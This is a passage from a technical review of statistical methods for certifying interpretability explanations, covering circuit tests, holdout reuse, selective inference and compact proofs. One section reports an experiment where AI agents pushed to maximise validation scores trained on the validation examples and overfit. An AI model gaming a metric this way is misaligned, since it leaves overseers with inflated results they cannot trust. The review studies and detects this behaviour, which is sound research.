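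The gap between the best set's success rate and the threshold matters much more. In one of the models, the best pair of heads had a success rate of 0.975, and certifying that two heads exceed 0.90 took a median of 391 tests. In GPT-2 Small, the best three-head set had a rate of 0.905, and certifying that three heads exceed 0.90 took a median of 93,916 tests. He and colleagues prove that any certificate sure to succeed needs at least ln(1/δ) / KL(best success rate, threshold) tests on average. For GPT-2 Small this is about 21,000, so even a better method would need many tests. Near the threshold, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of tests needed.

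In 3,600 simulated tests of false claims about the language models, the witness certificate never certified a false claim. In a harder test on a small recurrent network, with every candidate exactly at the threshold, the certificate certified the false claim in 1.4% of 50,000 runs.

### Counting evidence only from the proposal

Averaging over K candidates requires a complete list of them, but a large model has far too many sets of heads to list and test. We can instead let the search propose candidates one at a time and start a new gambler with a capital of 1 when each one is proposed.

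Suppose 1,000 sets all have a success rate of exactly 0.90, so any claim that a set's rate exceeds 0.90 is false. If we follow a gambler for each set, we can expect up to about 25 gamblers to reach a capital of 40 at some point by luck. If the search could propose one of their sets with the 40 already counted and give it half the total weight, its weighted capital would be 20 and we would assert the false claim immediately. Restarting the capital at 1 removes this advantage, because the new prompts are independent of the earlier luck.

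Each proposal j receives a weight, which we can't change after making the proposal. The weights must total at most 1, and the certificate sums weight × capital over all the proposals. The search can choose the next candidate and its weight using anything observed so far, including the results of the current tests, but not the inputs of future tests. Unlike the weights in an Occam bound, these weights don't have to be fixed before we see any evaluation data, because each candidate is tested only on data drawn after it is proposed.

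A convenient weight for the jth proposal is 1/(j(j + 1)), which gives weights of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, adding up to 1. The tenth proposal has a weight of 1/110. To bring the weighted total to 20 on its own, its capital must reach 2,200, whose natural logarithm is about 7.7. With equal weights over 10²⁶ possible sets, the logarithm would have to reach about 63. If the proposed set's success rate is 0.95 and the threshold is 0.90, a well-chosen bet adds about 0.0167 to the logarithm per test on average. The tenth proposal would need about 460 tests, compared with about 3,760 under equal weights.

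If the total reaches 20 only when several candidates are combined, we have shown that at least one set exceeds the threshold, but not which one. To certify a particular set, we should wait until its own weighted capital reaches 20.

The same argument applies beyond attention heads. For example, a language model could propose labels for a neuron, study the failures and propose better ones, with each label scored only on texts drawn after it was proposed. The tenth label could then pass without anyone having to count the labels that the language model might have written.

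### Registered tests of circuits

He and colleagues tried this on seven instruction-tuned language models with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were IOI, recalling a country's capital and answering simple multiple-choice questions, with 16 combinations of model and task in all. For each combination they:

1. Measured the effect of every head on 256 pairs of prompts, and searched for promising sets among the most influential heads.
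2. Estimated the success rates of the best sets on up to 4,000 more pairs.
3. Registered claims at thresholds from 0.5 to 0.98, with up to six weighted candidates per claim and a predicted range for the number of tests.
4. Drew new prompts and tested until the certificate succeeded or the budget ran out.
5. Checked every certified set on at least 5,000 further pairs.

They registered 224 claims and tested 223, leaving out one they expected to exceed its budget. They certified 220, using 32 to 45,329 tests each. The three failures were all in the smallest model at a threshold of 0.98, and each used its full budget of 200,000 tests. The most-tested sets there had observed success rates of 0.9804 to 0.9810.

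The high pass rate mainly reflects the preliminary estimates, since a claim was registered only if a set had already exceeded the threshold by at least 0.2 points on the pilot data. The predictions of how many tests each claim would need are more informative. For 196 of the 220 certified claims (89%), the number of tests fell within the predicted range, which should contain it 80% of the time. A researcher can therefore estimate fairly well, before testing a claim, how many tests it will need.

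Each certificate has its own 5% chance of error, so the guarantees alone would allow about 11 false claims among 220. The final check found none. Every certified set's success rate was above its threshold, though for five sets the margin was too small to be conclusive.

Weighting all possible sets equally would have required a median of 3.4 times as many tests. The 220 successful certificates took about 335,000 tests in total, while finding the candidates and estimating their success rates took about 8 million interventions.

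### Ruling out every smaller circuit

For a universal claim, each gambler bets that one set's success rate is below the threshold. We stop testing a set when its gambler's wealth reaches 20, and assert the claim when we have ruled out every smaller set. We don't need to correct for the number of sets, because if the claim is false, at least one set reaches the threshold, and we would have to wrongly rule out that set to assert the claim. The chance of doing so is at most 5%.

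Most sets fail so consistently that a few tests are enough to rule them out, but the total number of tests is still large because every set needs some. At a threshold of 0.90, two failures in a row rule out a set, since they would happen at most 1% of the time if its success rate were 0.90 or more. Ruling out all sets of one head took 672 to 2,560 tests per model, and ruling out all 56,280 to 165,600 pairs took between 110,000 and 330,000.

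We can test many sets on the same prompt, but we have to choose the sets before seeing any result on that prompt. If we tried a second set only on prompts where the first had failed, those prompts might be unusually hard, and we could wrongly rule out the second set.

All 118 universal claims passed. In six of the 16 combinations, the two kinds of certificate gave matching bounds at a threshold of 0.90, which established the exact size of the smallest circuit. Each exact size depends on two or three certificates, so its chance of error is at most 10% or 15%. In the other ten, the certificates gave only a range, such as three to five heads. Narrowing it would usually require ruling out all triples of heads. Even a model with 336 heads has about 6.3 million triples, which would take at least 12.5 million tests at two tests each.

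## Reusing the same held-out data many times

We can't always draw new inputs for every revised explanation, because the inputs may be rare documents or a person may have to judge each one by hand. Researchers then test successive explanations on the same holdout and use each result to guide the next attempt. Statisticians call this *adaptive data analysis*. It can badly inflate an explanation's score even if nobody looks at the held-out inputs.

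### A vote among random explanations

Suppose an analyst has 1,000 held-out inputs and writes 1,000 explanations of a neuron, each of which predicts at random whether the neuron fires on a given input. The analyst scores each explanation on the holdout and flips those that score below 50%, swapping their "yes" and "no" predictions. The final explanation is a majority vote of all 1,000, and it scores about 79% on the holdout but 50% on any other inputs.

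The 79% comes from four steps:

1. A random explanation's holdout score has a standard deviation of 0.5/√1,000, or 1.6 percentage points. On average it lies 1.26 points from 50%.
2. After the flips, every score is at or above 50%. On any held-out input, each explanation is therefore right with probability of about 0.5126.
3. On average, 512.6 of the 1,000 votes on an input are right, with a standard deviation of 15.8. The 500 votes needed for a majority are 0.80 standard deviations below that average.
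4. A normally distributed number is above that point about 79% of the time.

The union bound has to count every explanation the vote could have been. The vote depends on 1,000 flips, all determined by the holdout, so it could have been any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ explanations. Counting all of them gives a margin of 59 points, which covers the actual error of 29. An analyst who counted only 1,001 explanations, treating the vote as one fixed in advance, would get a margin of 7.3 points and wrongly claim a true score of at least 71%.

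*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a version of this attack on machine-learning competitions, where entrants see their scores on hidden answers. The attacker discards the low-scoring guesses instead of flipping them. In a simulation with 4,000 hidden answers, the attacker's public score became strongly biased upward, while their accuracy on 8,000 other answers stayed at chance. Rounding the scores to five decimal places didn't help, because the attacker only needs to know which guesses score above 50%.

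The same thing can happen without any intention to cheat. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulation by Freedman, who picked the variables that correlated significantly with an outcome and then fitted a regression to the same data. The results were statistically significant even though the variables had no real relationship to the outcome. A label such as "fires on dates, surnames or legal terms" can fail in the same way if each part was included because it slightly raised the score on one sample.

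The attack needs only two rounds of questions. The first tests 1,000 explanations fixed in advance, and the second tests one explanation that depends on their scores. According to *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2024), one extra round can raise the largest error among k explanations from the order of √(ln k / n) to the order of √(k/n).

### Adding noise to the scores

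The vote works because each exact score reveals a little about the held-out inputs. We can hide much of this information by adding random noise to every score before the analyst sees it. If the noise has a standard deviation of five points, the analyst flips many explanations the wrong way, and the vote scores only about 60% on the holdout. But the same noise typically makes a good explanation's reported score wrong by several points.

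*Differential privacy* is a way to measure how much an answer can depend on any single input. A procedure is ε-differentially private if replacing one input in the data changes the probability of every possible result by a factor of at most e^ε. Researchers developed the idea to protect people whose records are in a dataset, but it also limits overfitting, for the following reason:

1. Suppose a private procedure uses the holdout to choose an explanation. Consider the probability that this explanation is right on the first held-out input.
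2. Replace the first input with a new one and run the procedure again. Because the procedure is private, the probability that its choice is right on the original first input is at least e^(−ε) times what it was.
3. The original first input played no part in the second choice, so for that choice it is simply a new input. The probability of being right on it is the expected true score.
4. The same argument applies to every input. The expected observed score is therefore at most e^ε times the expected true score.

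With ε = 0.05, an expected observed score of 90% means an expected true score of at least 85.6%. This guarantee holds only on average over possible holdouts, but Dwork and colleagues also bound the probability of a large error. If the choice is τ-differentially private, the observed score exceeds the true score by τ or more with probability at most 3e^(−τ²n). For n = 2,000 inputs and τ = 0.05, this bound is about 2%.

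Differential privacy suits adaptive searches because anything computed from private answers is also private. This means we don't need to know how the analyst chooses the next explanation. But privacy losses add up, so ten answers with ε = 0.005 each have a total ε of up to 0.05. Making an average over n inputs ε-private requires adding noise of typical size 1/(nε). With 2,000 inputs, the noise in each of these ten answers is typically ten percentage points, which is too much for most purposes. A more careful calculation shows that the total loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of answers, which helps when there are many.

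### The reusable holdout

We can save noise by answering from the holdout only when the search has gone wrong. Thresholdout, an algorithm by Dwork and colleagues, does this for analysts who have full access to a separate set of search data:

1. Compute the explanation's average score on the search data and on the holdout.
2. If the two averages differ by less than a slightly noisy threshold, return the score on the search data.
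3. Otherwise, return the holdout score with noise added, and reduce a budget B by one.
4. Stop answering when the budget is used up.

Thresholdout defeats the voting attack. The random explanations score close to 50% on both sets, so with a threshold of ten points the analyst gets back only search scores, which they could have computed themselves. If they build the vote from 1,000 search inputs, it scores about 79% on those inputs and 50% on the holdout, so Thresholdout returns roughly 50% and uses one unit of the budget.

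Thresholdout can test a number of explanations exponential in n, provided that few of them overfit the search data. But the constants in the proof are large. To get 1,000 answers that are all within ten points of the truth, with 95% confidence and a budget of ten, the theorem requires about 17 million held-out inputs. Testing each explanation on its own fresh sample would take about 530 inputs per explanation, or 530,000 in total. By these formulas, Thresholdout needs fewer inputs only when there are more than about 30,000 explanations. It may work well with far less data than the proof requires, but the guarantee would no longer apply.

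### The Ladder

In a competition, entrants mainly need to know whether they have beaten their best score. Blum and Hardt use this to limit what entrants can learn about the held-out data from their scores. Their algorithm, the Ladder, has a step size η. If a new entry beats the entrant's best score so far by more than η, the entrant receives the new score, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise, they receive the old best score.

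Scores lie between 0 and 1, so there can be at most about 1/η improvements, however many entries there are. A list of when the improvements happened and what the rounded scores were describes everything the entrant has learned. The number of possible lists is limited, and each one determines the next entry, so the union bound can cover them all.

With 10,000 held-out inputs, 1,000 entries and η = 0.05, the resulting bound on the error of the best score is 16 points. A million entries would raise it to only 19. Both bounds are large, but they hold for any strategy, including the voting attack.

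Blum and Hardt also propose a version that sets the step size automatically, by requiring each new entry to beat the previous best score by one standard error of the difference. They describe this test as mainly heuristic. In the simulated attack, it kept the score within the range expected from chance. When they ran it on 1,785 real entries from a photo-quality competition, it produced almost the same ranking as the original.

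The guarantee is weaker if one person uses several accounts and combines what they learn. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of held-out inputs the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The same would apply to several interpretability agents that share a holdout and exchange results.

### How many explanations a holdout can support

The table shows how the error grows with the number of explanations k, leaving out constants, and roughly how many explanations one can evaluate on n inputs at a fixed error.

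| What the analyst receives | Error | Explanations supported |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores, all explanations fixed in advance | √(ln k / n) | Exponentially many in n |
| Exact scores, explanations chosen adaptively | √(k/n) | About n |
| Scores with Gaussian noise | k^(1/4)/√n | About n² |
| Scores from a method suited to r rounds of adaptive choice | r√(ln k / n) | Exponentially many, if r is well below √n |
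| Thresholdout's answers | Depends on k and the budget B | Exponentially many, if fewer than about n² overfit |
| The Ladder's best score | (ln(kn) / n)^(1/3) | Exponentially many, but only the best one gets a score |

The limit of about n² for noisy scores is close to the best possible in general. Dwork and colleagues report that Hardt and Ullman, and then Steinke and Ullman, proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that no efficient algorithm can accurately answer more than about n² adaptively chosen questions from an adversary who knows the true population. Thresholdout and the Ladder avoid this limit because they don't guarantee an accurate score for every explanation. The result limits what anyone can guarantee, but it doesn't predict how much a typical search will overfit, because a researcher isn't an adversary.

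Slower algorithms can answer exponentially many questions, but their running time often grows exponentially with the size of each input. In *Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions*, Huh (2026) finds an exception. If we know how to sample the inputs and only their yes-or-no labels are unknown, an efficient algorithm needs a number of labelled inputs that grows only logarithmically with the number of questions. This could suit prompts that a script generates and people label. If labels are also easy to get, we can draw fresh inputs instead of reusing old ones.

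### Returning only one bit

Dwork and colleagues propose a second method, SparseValidate, which returns only the yes-or-no result of each test and stops after a set number of "yes" answers. A "yes" might mean that an explanation failed. If "yes" answers are rare, fairly few sequences of answers are possible. The test can use any score, even a correlation that isn't an average of per-input scores, as long as we know how often the test would give a misleading result for an explanation fixed in advance.

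Bertran and colleagues combine this idea with the Ladder. Their search submits one candidate after another and learns only whether each beats the best so far. Before starting, we fix the maximum number of submissions T and the maximum number of improvements K. The bound then follows in four steps:

1. The first submission always counts as an improvement, because there is nothing to beat.
2. The candidate at the jth improvement is determined by which of the other T − 1 submissions were the j − 1 later improvements. There are at most N = C(T − 1, j − 1) possibilities, the number of ways to choose j − 1 items from T − 1.
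3. For each possibility, we could run the search with those answers typed in by hand, without touching the holdout. The resulting candidate is fixed in advance, so Hoeffding's bound applies to it.
4. We give each improvement an equal share δ/K of the error probability and apply the union bound over its N possibilities.

The margin at the jth improvement is therefore

√( ln(2NK/δ) / 2n ).

With 5,000 inputs, 50 submissions, seven improvements and δ = 0.05, N is 1 at the first improvement and about 14 million at the seventh. The margins, in order, are 2.4, 3.1, 3.6, 3.9, 4.2, 4.5 and 4.7 points. If we instead divided the 5,000 inputs into 50 fresh samples of 100, each margin would be 19.5 points.

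One-bit answers alone do not prevent overfitting to the held-out data. The voting attack also needs only one bit per explanation, but it uses 1,000 bits, each of which could be 0 or 1. Here there are at most 50 bits, and at most seven of them indicate an improvement.

We can look at the numerical scores after the search, since the bound covers them. But once anyone has seen them, the bound for a later search on the same inputs would have to account for that information too.

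### What agents did with a reused validation set

Bertran and colleagues tested this by having AI agents built on Claude Opus try to improve machine-learning models. They used eight datasets, covering tables, text classification, images, language modelling, image generation and reward modelling. The agents repeatedly scored their models on a validation set, and the researchers kept a separate holdout that the agents never used.

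When the agents received full numerical scores, their validation and holdout performance stayed close on all eight datasets. With one-bit answers, they did as well or slightly better on the holdout than with full scores, so limiting the feedback did not noticeably hurt their performance. On the five classification datasets, the validation and holdout scores differed by at most 1.9 points, which was within the guaranteed margins.

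The researchers then tried to cause overfitting. They told agents to maximise validation performance "at all costs", gave them direct access to the validation examples and, for several tasks, used smaller validation sets or added errors to the labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. The agents had often trained their models on the validation examples. This shows that agents can exploit data they can read, but the experiment didn't measure how much they would overfit if they saw only the scores.

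To detect the 38 cases, the researchers summarised each agent's method in at most 128 tokens and gave the summary to a new agent that didn't have the validation data. The new agent fell well short of the original validation result in all 38 cases, and in six of the other 64. If a researcher scored an explanation by hand, we could similarly give the written explanation to someone who hasn't seen the sample and compare the scores.

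In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a language model improve a program that classifies forest cover. The model proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds, and every round used the same evaluation set. When that set had 2,000 inputs, keeping the best-scoring change led to about 390 accepted changes over 30 runs, 75 of which did not improve performance on separate data. Their method, REUSE, returns only the decision about which change to accept, if any, and corrects for every possible history of decisions. It accepted about 96 changes, all of which improved performance on the separate data, and the final programs were about as good as those produced by keeping the best-scoring change.

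This doesn't show that the correction for adaptive choice was needed, because a simpler rule that corrected only for the number of comparisons also accepted no false changes. However, the simpler rule's final programs had improved much less.

### Why benchmark reuse has done little harm

Machine-learning researchers have reused the same public test sets for years, apparently with little overfitting. Bertran and colleagues cite two 2019 studies of this. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two popular image benchmarks and found that models were less accurate on the new images, but improvements on the old ones mostly carried over. Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final scores in over a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

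There are several possible reasons. Successful methods can usually be described by a short list of familiar choices, so they can't contain much information about a particular test set. Competing models also make similar predictions, so there are fewer distinct candidates than submissions. Finally, Blum and Hardt suggest that people who check only whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are in effect running the Ladder algorithm.

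Some of this carries over to explanations. A neuron label of a few words is as compressible as a training recipe, and scores dropped only slightly when Choi and colleagues rescored their chosen labels on new text. A circuit made of a thousand connections can encode much more about the sample than a short label can.

Sample size is a bigger difference, since popular benchmarks have thousands of test inputs while interpretability studies sometimes use a few dozen. With 100 inputs, a majority vote among 25 random explanations, each flipped if it scores below 50%, scores about 65% on those inputs. Interpretability researchers also usually read the inputs and activations, especially where an explanation fails, whereas competition entrants see only a score. This makes the researchers more like the agents that could read the validation examples, though the researchers aren't instructed to exploit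 what they read. I therefore wouldn't use the good record of benchmarks to justify reusing held-out data in interpretability, except perhaps for short labels scored on large samples.

### Agents that revise a hypothesis until it passes

Some interpretability agents have this kind of reuse built into their design. HYVE, which Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, introduce, starts from a circuit that someone has already located and tries to explain what each component does. For each component, a language model:

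1. runs code to examine the component's activations or attention patterns;
2. proposes a hypothesis about its role;
3. writes and runs an intervention to test the hypothesis, and decides whether the result supports it;
4. returns to step 2 if the result refutes the hypothesis, with the refuted version added to its context.

The agent tries at most three hypotheses per component. If none passes, it keeps the last one as a tentative explanation, so anyone reporting the results should state which explanations passed a test and which are only tentative.

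Khan and colleagues tested HYVE on 84 small networks with known circuits, containing 163 components in total. With the best language model for each task, it chose the correct type of role for 79% of components and described 83% of the networks' tasks correctly. Skipping the validation loop, in which hypotheses are tested and revised, lowered the share of tasks described correctly by 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the language model. Because the correct roles are known, one could check for overfitting by comparing the accuracy of hypotheses that passed on the first attempt with that of hypotheses that passed on the third.

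The guarantee for a hypothesis that passed depends on what the agent could have learned from the test inputs. Suppose those inputs are separate from the ones it examined in step 1, and it learns only that a hypothesis failed. The second hypothesis is then determined by one failure and the third by two, so there are three candidates. With 1,000 test inputs, the margin for an accuracy-type score is 4.9 points, compared with 4.3 for a single hypothesis. If the same inputs are used for all 163 components, there are 489 candidates and the margin is 7.0 points.

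The same count applies to longer searches. An agent that stops at the first hypothesis that passes can test up to 50, revising after each failure, with the same margin as for a list of 50 written in advance. This is because each run of failures can lead to only one next hypothesis.

HYVE's agent gets much more information than this. It gets the numerical output of its own code and can run code up to five times per stage, partly because the code often crashes. If every validation run returned only "pass", "fail" or "crash", 15 runs would allow at most 14 million histories, and the margin with 1,000 inputs would be 10 points. Unrestricted numerical output allows too many histories for this count to give a useful margin. We would have to set a length limit and count the hypotheses the agent could have written within it, or test the final hypothesis on fresh inputs.

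Showing the agent its failures widens the margin especially sharply. Suppose an agent searches for an IOI circuit with 2,000 prompts drawn from the 297,000 possible ones, and sees three failing prompts after each of its first two attempts. Those six prompts could have been almost any from the full set, so the margin rises from 3.5 points to 14. If the circuit must have exactly three heads, counting all such circuits instead of the possible feedback gives a smaller margin of 6.5 points. We have to choose which to count before the search.

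The feedback is easy to limit if a separate program controls the test inputs:

- Give the agent its own set of inputs to explore freely, and take any failing examples it sees from that set.
- Fix the score, the threshold, the margin and the maximum number of attempts before the search.
- Have the separate program run the test, and return "pass" only if the observed score minus the margin reaches the threshold.
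- Stop at the first pass, and keep numerical scores from the agent until the search is over.

The separate program also needs a suitable test for each hypothesis. HYVE's language model designs its own tests, and human raters gave the plans from the three strongest models average marks of only 1.24 to 1.71 out of 2. One hypothesis was that a component combines information from earlier words, but the proposed test didn't cover that part of the claim. A false hypothesis can pass such a test on any number of new inputs.

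## Correcting for the selection when choice and test share the data

Some explanations concern a single input, so we cannot hold out data or draw new data to test them. A saliency map, for example, marks the parts of one image that most influenced a network's classification of it. To find out whether the marked region is more than a product of noise, we have to test it on the same pixels that produced it. Nishino, Shiraishi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference* that this double dipping is unavoidable.

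An ordinary p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as ours if there were no real effect, counting every dataset we might have obtained. *Selective inference* corrects for the selection by using a selective p-value, which counts only the datasets that would have led to the same choice.

### The smallest case

Suppose a measurement z follows a standard normal distribution when there is no effect, and a researcher reports it only if it exceeds 2. The researcher reports 2.2. The usual one-sided p-value is the chance of exceeding 2.2, which is 0.014. But we would never have heard about a z below 2, and the chance of exceeding 2 is only 0.0228. The corrected p-value is

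P(z > 2.2, given z > 2) = 0.0139 / 0.0228 = 0.61.

So if there were no effect, 61% of reported results would be at least this high. With the correction, z has to reach about 3.05 to pass a 5% test. Otherwise every reported result would pass, because even a z of 2 has a p-value of 0.023.

We can correct a confidence interval in the same way. The ordinary 95% interval for the true mean runs from 0.24 to 4.16, and the corrected one runs from −16.3 to 3.7. The lower limit is so low because z only just passed the cut-off of 2. A true mean far below zero would rarely produce a z above 2, but when it did, z would usually be just above 2, as it is here. If z were 5, the corrected interval would run from 2.96 to 6.96, almost the same as the ordinary one.

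Picking the best of several candidates works similarly, with the runner-up's score as the cut-off. *Inference conditional on selection* gives the result for independent scores with normal errors of known variance. If the winner's z is 3.1, the corrected p-value is 0.72 when the runner-up's z is 3.0 and 0.006 when it is 1.0, compared with an uncorrected 0.001. In the review's simulations, an ordinary 90% interval for the winner contained its true mean in under 1% of datasets when there was no signal and in 89% when the signal was strong.

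### Tracing the selection through a network

A network's choice of region is much harder to describe than "z exceeds 2". Ichiro Takeuchi's group at Nagoya University and the research institute RIKEN has worked out how to do it for several kinds of network. Miwa, Le Duy and Takeuchi (2023), in *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*, treat an image as an unknown true picture plus independent normal noise of known variance at each pixel. A saliency method gives each pixel a score, and the salient region consists of the pixels whose scores reach a threshold. One of their tests compares the region's average brightness with that of the same region in a reference image, such as a healthy person's brain scan. It has four steps:

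1. Compute the difference in average brightness, measured in standard errors, and call it z.
2. Hold everything else about the two images fixed and let z vary. As z rises, the region gets evenly brighter in the first image and darker in the reference image.
3. Find every value of z for which the network would select exactly the same region.
4. Compute the p-value among those values of z only.

The third step is possible because many networks are *piecewise linear*. For instance, the common operation ReLU returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so its graph consists of two straight pieces. Combining such operations gives another piecewise linear function, so each pixel's saliency score, plotted against z, is a series of straight segments. On a segment where the score is κz + ρ, it crosses the threshold τ at z = (τ − ρ)/κ.

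Suppose one pixel's score is 0 up to z = 0.5 and 2z − 1 after that, and the threshold is 3. The pixel belongs to the region when z is at least 2, as in the smallest case. If a second pixel would join at z = 2.5, the region stays the same only between 2 and 2.5, and the p-value for a z of 2.2 is 0.47.

In Miwa and colleagues' software, each layer of the network records the range of z over which its current straight piece applies, so researchers don't have to derive the selection event by hand for each new network.

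Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer*, extend the method to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compute attention weights between them. Attention isn't piecewise linear, so their program evaluates the attention map at many values of z, with smaller steps where a pixel's score is close to the threshold. They prove that the error in the p-value goes to zero as the steps shrink, if the scores vary smoothly enough. In practice they set the step sizes by rules of thumb, which they acknowledge may not hold for every transformer.

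### Results for salient regions and attention maps

| | Salient regions (Miwa and colleagues) | Attention maps (Shiraishi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | The region has the same average true brightness as the same region of a reference image | The average true brightness is the same inside and outside the region |
| Noise | Normal, independent between pixels, known variance | Normal, known variances and correlations |
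| False positives at the 5% level, uncorrected | Above 5% | Above 5% |
| False positives at the 5% level, corrected | Controlled at 5% | Controlled at 5% |
| Power | Highest of the valid methods compared | Much higher than a union bound |
| Scan without a tumour: uncorrected and corrected p-value | 0.00 and 0.78 | 0.000 and 0.801 |
| Scan with a tumour: uncorrected and corrected p-value | 0.00 and 0.0002 | 0.000 and 0.000 |

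Both teams measured false positives on images of pure noise with 64 to 4,096 pixels, using 1,000 images per setting. The brain scans are individual examples, so they don't establish an error rate on real images.

The union bound has little power here because any set of pixels could be the region. An image of 256 pixels has 2²⁵⁶ possible regions, so the brightness difference would have to reach about 19 standard errors, instead of the usual two, to be significant at the 5% level. Conditioning on more than the region itself also gives a valid test, but Miwa and colleagues found that this test detected fewer real regions.

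Shiraishi and colleagues also tried a permutation test, which shuffles the pixels and recomputes the attention map each time. It failed to control false positives in all settings, probably because shuffling destroys the correlations between neighbouring pixels that some settings included.

To see how much the normal noise matters, they replaced it with five families of slightly different distributions. The corrected test was too cautious for one family and produced slightly too many false positives for three. It failed for the fifth, which adds an exponentially distributed term to normal noise and so has a longer tail on one side. Estimating the variance from the test image itself caused no problem in their simulations.

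### What a small p-value establishes

Both null hypotheses are about the brightness of pixels. The network determines which region we test, but the test statistic does not use the network's output. A small p-value for an attention map therefore shows that the highlighted region of this image differs from its surroundings by more than noise. *Bounded P-values in Parametric Programming-based Selective Inference* (2023) describes a test that makes the same comparison between a salient region and the rest of the image.

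None of these tests shows that the model uses the region. If attention falls on a bright hospital marker in the corner of an X-ray, the marker will pass easily, even if removing it would leave the diagnosis unchanged. Conversely, the model might rely on a region's texture even though the region has the same average brightness as the rest of the image. Shiraishi and colleagues note that one could test other image features by applying filters first. That would help with texture, but finding out whether the model uses a region requires changing the input, for example by replacing the region's pixels, and measuring how the output changes.

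The randomness here comes from the noise in one image, whereas in Hoeffding's bound it comes from drawing inputs from a population. A small p-value for one scan therefore does not bound how often the network highlights real differences in other scans.

### Recent extensions

Nishino and colleagues' test for graph networks compares the salient and non-salient parts of a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference*, apply the approach to microscope slides of tissue. They compare a high-attention patch with a similar patch of normal tissue, and correct for the choice of both. They warn that high attention may come from staining artefacts instead of disease. If the normal patches lack the artefact, the test could still produce a small p-value, because the patches really do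 differ.

Other work from August and September 2026 covers feature selection (*Automatic Statistical Test for Rationally Expressible Algorithms by Selective Inference*) and clusters in a network's internal representations (*Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces*).

*Post-ADC Inference* (Nishino, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026) is the extension closest to adaptive choice. An optimisation program uses earlier measurements to pick each new one, and a researcher then uses the same data to compare the best and worst regions it found. The correction conditions on the program's whole sequence of choices as well as the final comparison. It assumes nothing about the function the program explores. However, it requires that the measurement noise is normal, with a variance that is known or estimated from separate data, and that every choice breaks down into piecewise linear steps.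 A language model that rewrites a label after reading the cases where the label failed doesn't meet the last condition.

### What the correction requires

To compute a selective p-value, we need to know the noise distribution and have a selection rule specified precisely enough to work out what it would have chosen on other data. A researcher who inspects a model freely, for example by scrolling through activations and following a hunch to a label, has no noise model for what they saw and can't say which other datasets would have led them to the same label.

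An automated search is easier to rerun. In principle, we could simulate many datasets with no real effect, run a labelling agent on each and keep those on which it returned the same label as on the real data. But an agent that can write almost any sentence would rarely return exactly the same one, so we would keep almost no datasets to compare with the real one.

Even a precise rule can limit how people search. The review's analysis of cell types was meant to include heavy processing of the data before grouping the cells. The available correction covered only simpler pipelines, so this method had to be used without that processing.

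The third drawback is a loss of power, because a narrow win can leave almost no information for the test, as the smallest case shows. *Inference conditional on selection* cites a proof by Kivaranovic and Leeb that the expected width of fully conditional intervals is infinite. Adding a little noise to the data before selection makes the intervals much narrower, but the method still requires a written rule.

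### Covering every selection, or splitting each observation

Berk and colleagues (2013) developed a method for regressions whose variables were chosen using the same data, and it does not need a rule. Its intervals are wide enough to hold for every possible selection of variables at once, just as the union bound holds for every candidate in a class.

The guarantee is weaker in one respect, because it covers the overall error rate and not the error rate for each possible choice. In the review's simulation, one candidate has a true mean of 4 and the others have 0. Union-bound intervals with a nominal level of 90% contained the winner's true mean in 98% of all datasets, but in only about 81% of those where noise made the wrong candidate win. The review favours conditional guarantees because the interval is least reliable when the choice is also wrong. A certificate only has to limit the overall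 error rate, so simultaneous intervals are enough.

*Data fission*, which Leiner and colleagues proposed, splits each observation instead of dividing the sample. Suppose a scan X has normal noise with known variance σ². We generate fresh noise W with the same distribution and make two copies:

X + W and X − W.

The covariance of the two copies is σ² − σ² = 0, and for normal variables that makes them independent. We can study the first copy in any way we like to choose a region, then test that region on the second copy with an ordinary test. Each copy has twice the original noise variance, so standard errors are about 41% larger than on the original scan. If we use the wrong value for σ², the copies are not independent and the test can be invalid.

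Another drawback for saliency maps is that the region comes from running the network on the noisier copy, so the network might highlight a different region in the original scan.

The review calls this independent version *data thinning* and keeps *fission* for splits whose two parts remain dependent. A single yes-or-no result, such as whether a label is right on one input, can't be split into two independent, informative parts. Fission can handle such data, but the test must allow for the dependence, which standard software doesn't do. When an explanation has scores on many independent inputs, it is simpler to hold some of them back.

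## Proving the explanation for every input

Some claims cover few enough inputs that we can check them all, which leaves no sampling error to bound. Suppose the three-head IOI claim paired each of its 297,000 prompts with one corrupted prompt saved in advance. Three runs of GPT-2 Small per prompt, or 891,000 in all, would then give the circuit's true score. We could score any number of circuits this way and keep the best one without correcting for the selection, because every observed score would be a true score. But the actual claim involves a new corrupted prompt for each test, which allows about 270 billion pairs, too many to run.

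A proof can cover sets of that size, and even infinite ones, by reasoning from the network's weights instead of running every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) build such proofs from two parts in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. The first is an argument that, for any weights, the result of a certain calculation on them is no higher than the network's accuracy. The second is a record of that calculation for the specific network.

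Neither part uses an evaluation sample, so it doesn't matter how a researcher found the idea for the proof. They can study the network for months, try hundreds of arguments and discard those that give poor results. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on each of their networks. Reporting the strategy with the highest lower bound is legitimate because all 102 bounds are true. By contrast, picking the highest score among the thousand worthless labels was misleading because chance had pushed that score above its true value.

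Selection can still affect which proofs people report. If someone tries twenty groups of inputs and reports the one for which the proof worked, the theorem is true but covers only that group.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random seed, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network has one attention head, no feed-forward layers and about 8,300 weights. On average, the networks are right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (16.8 million) possible inputs.

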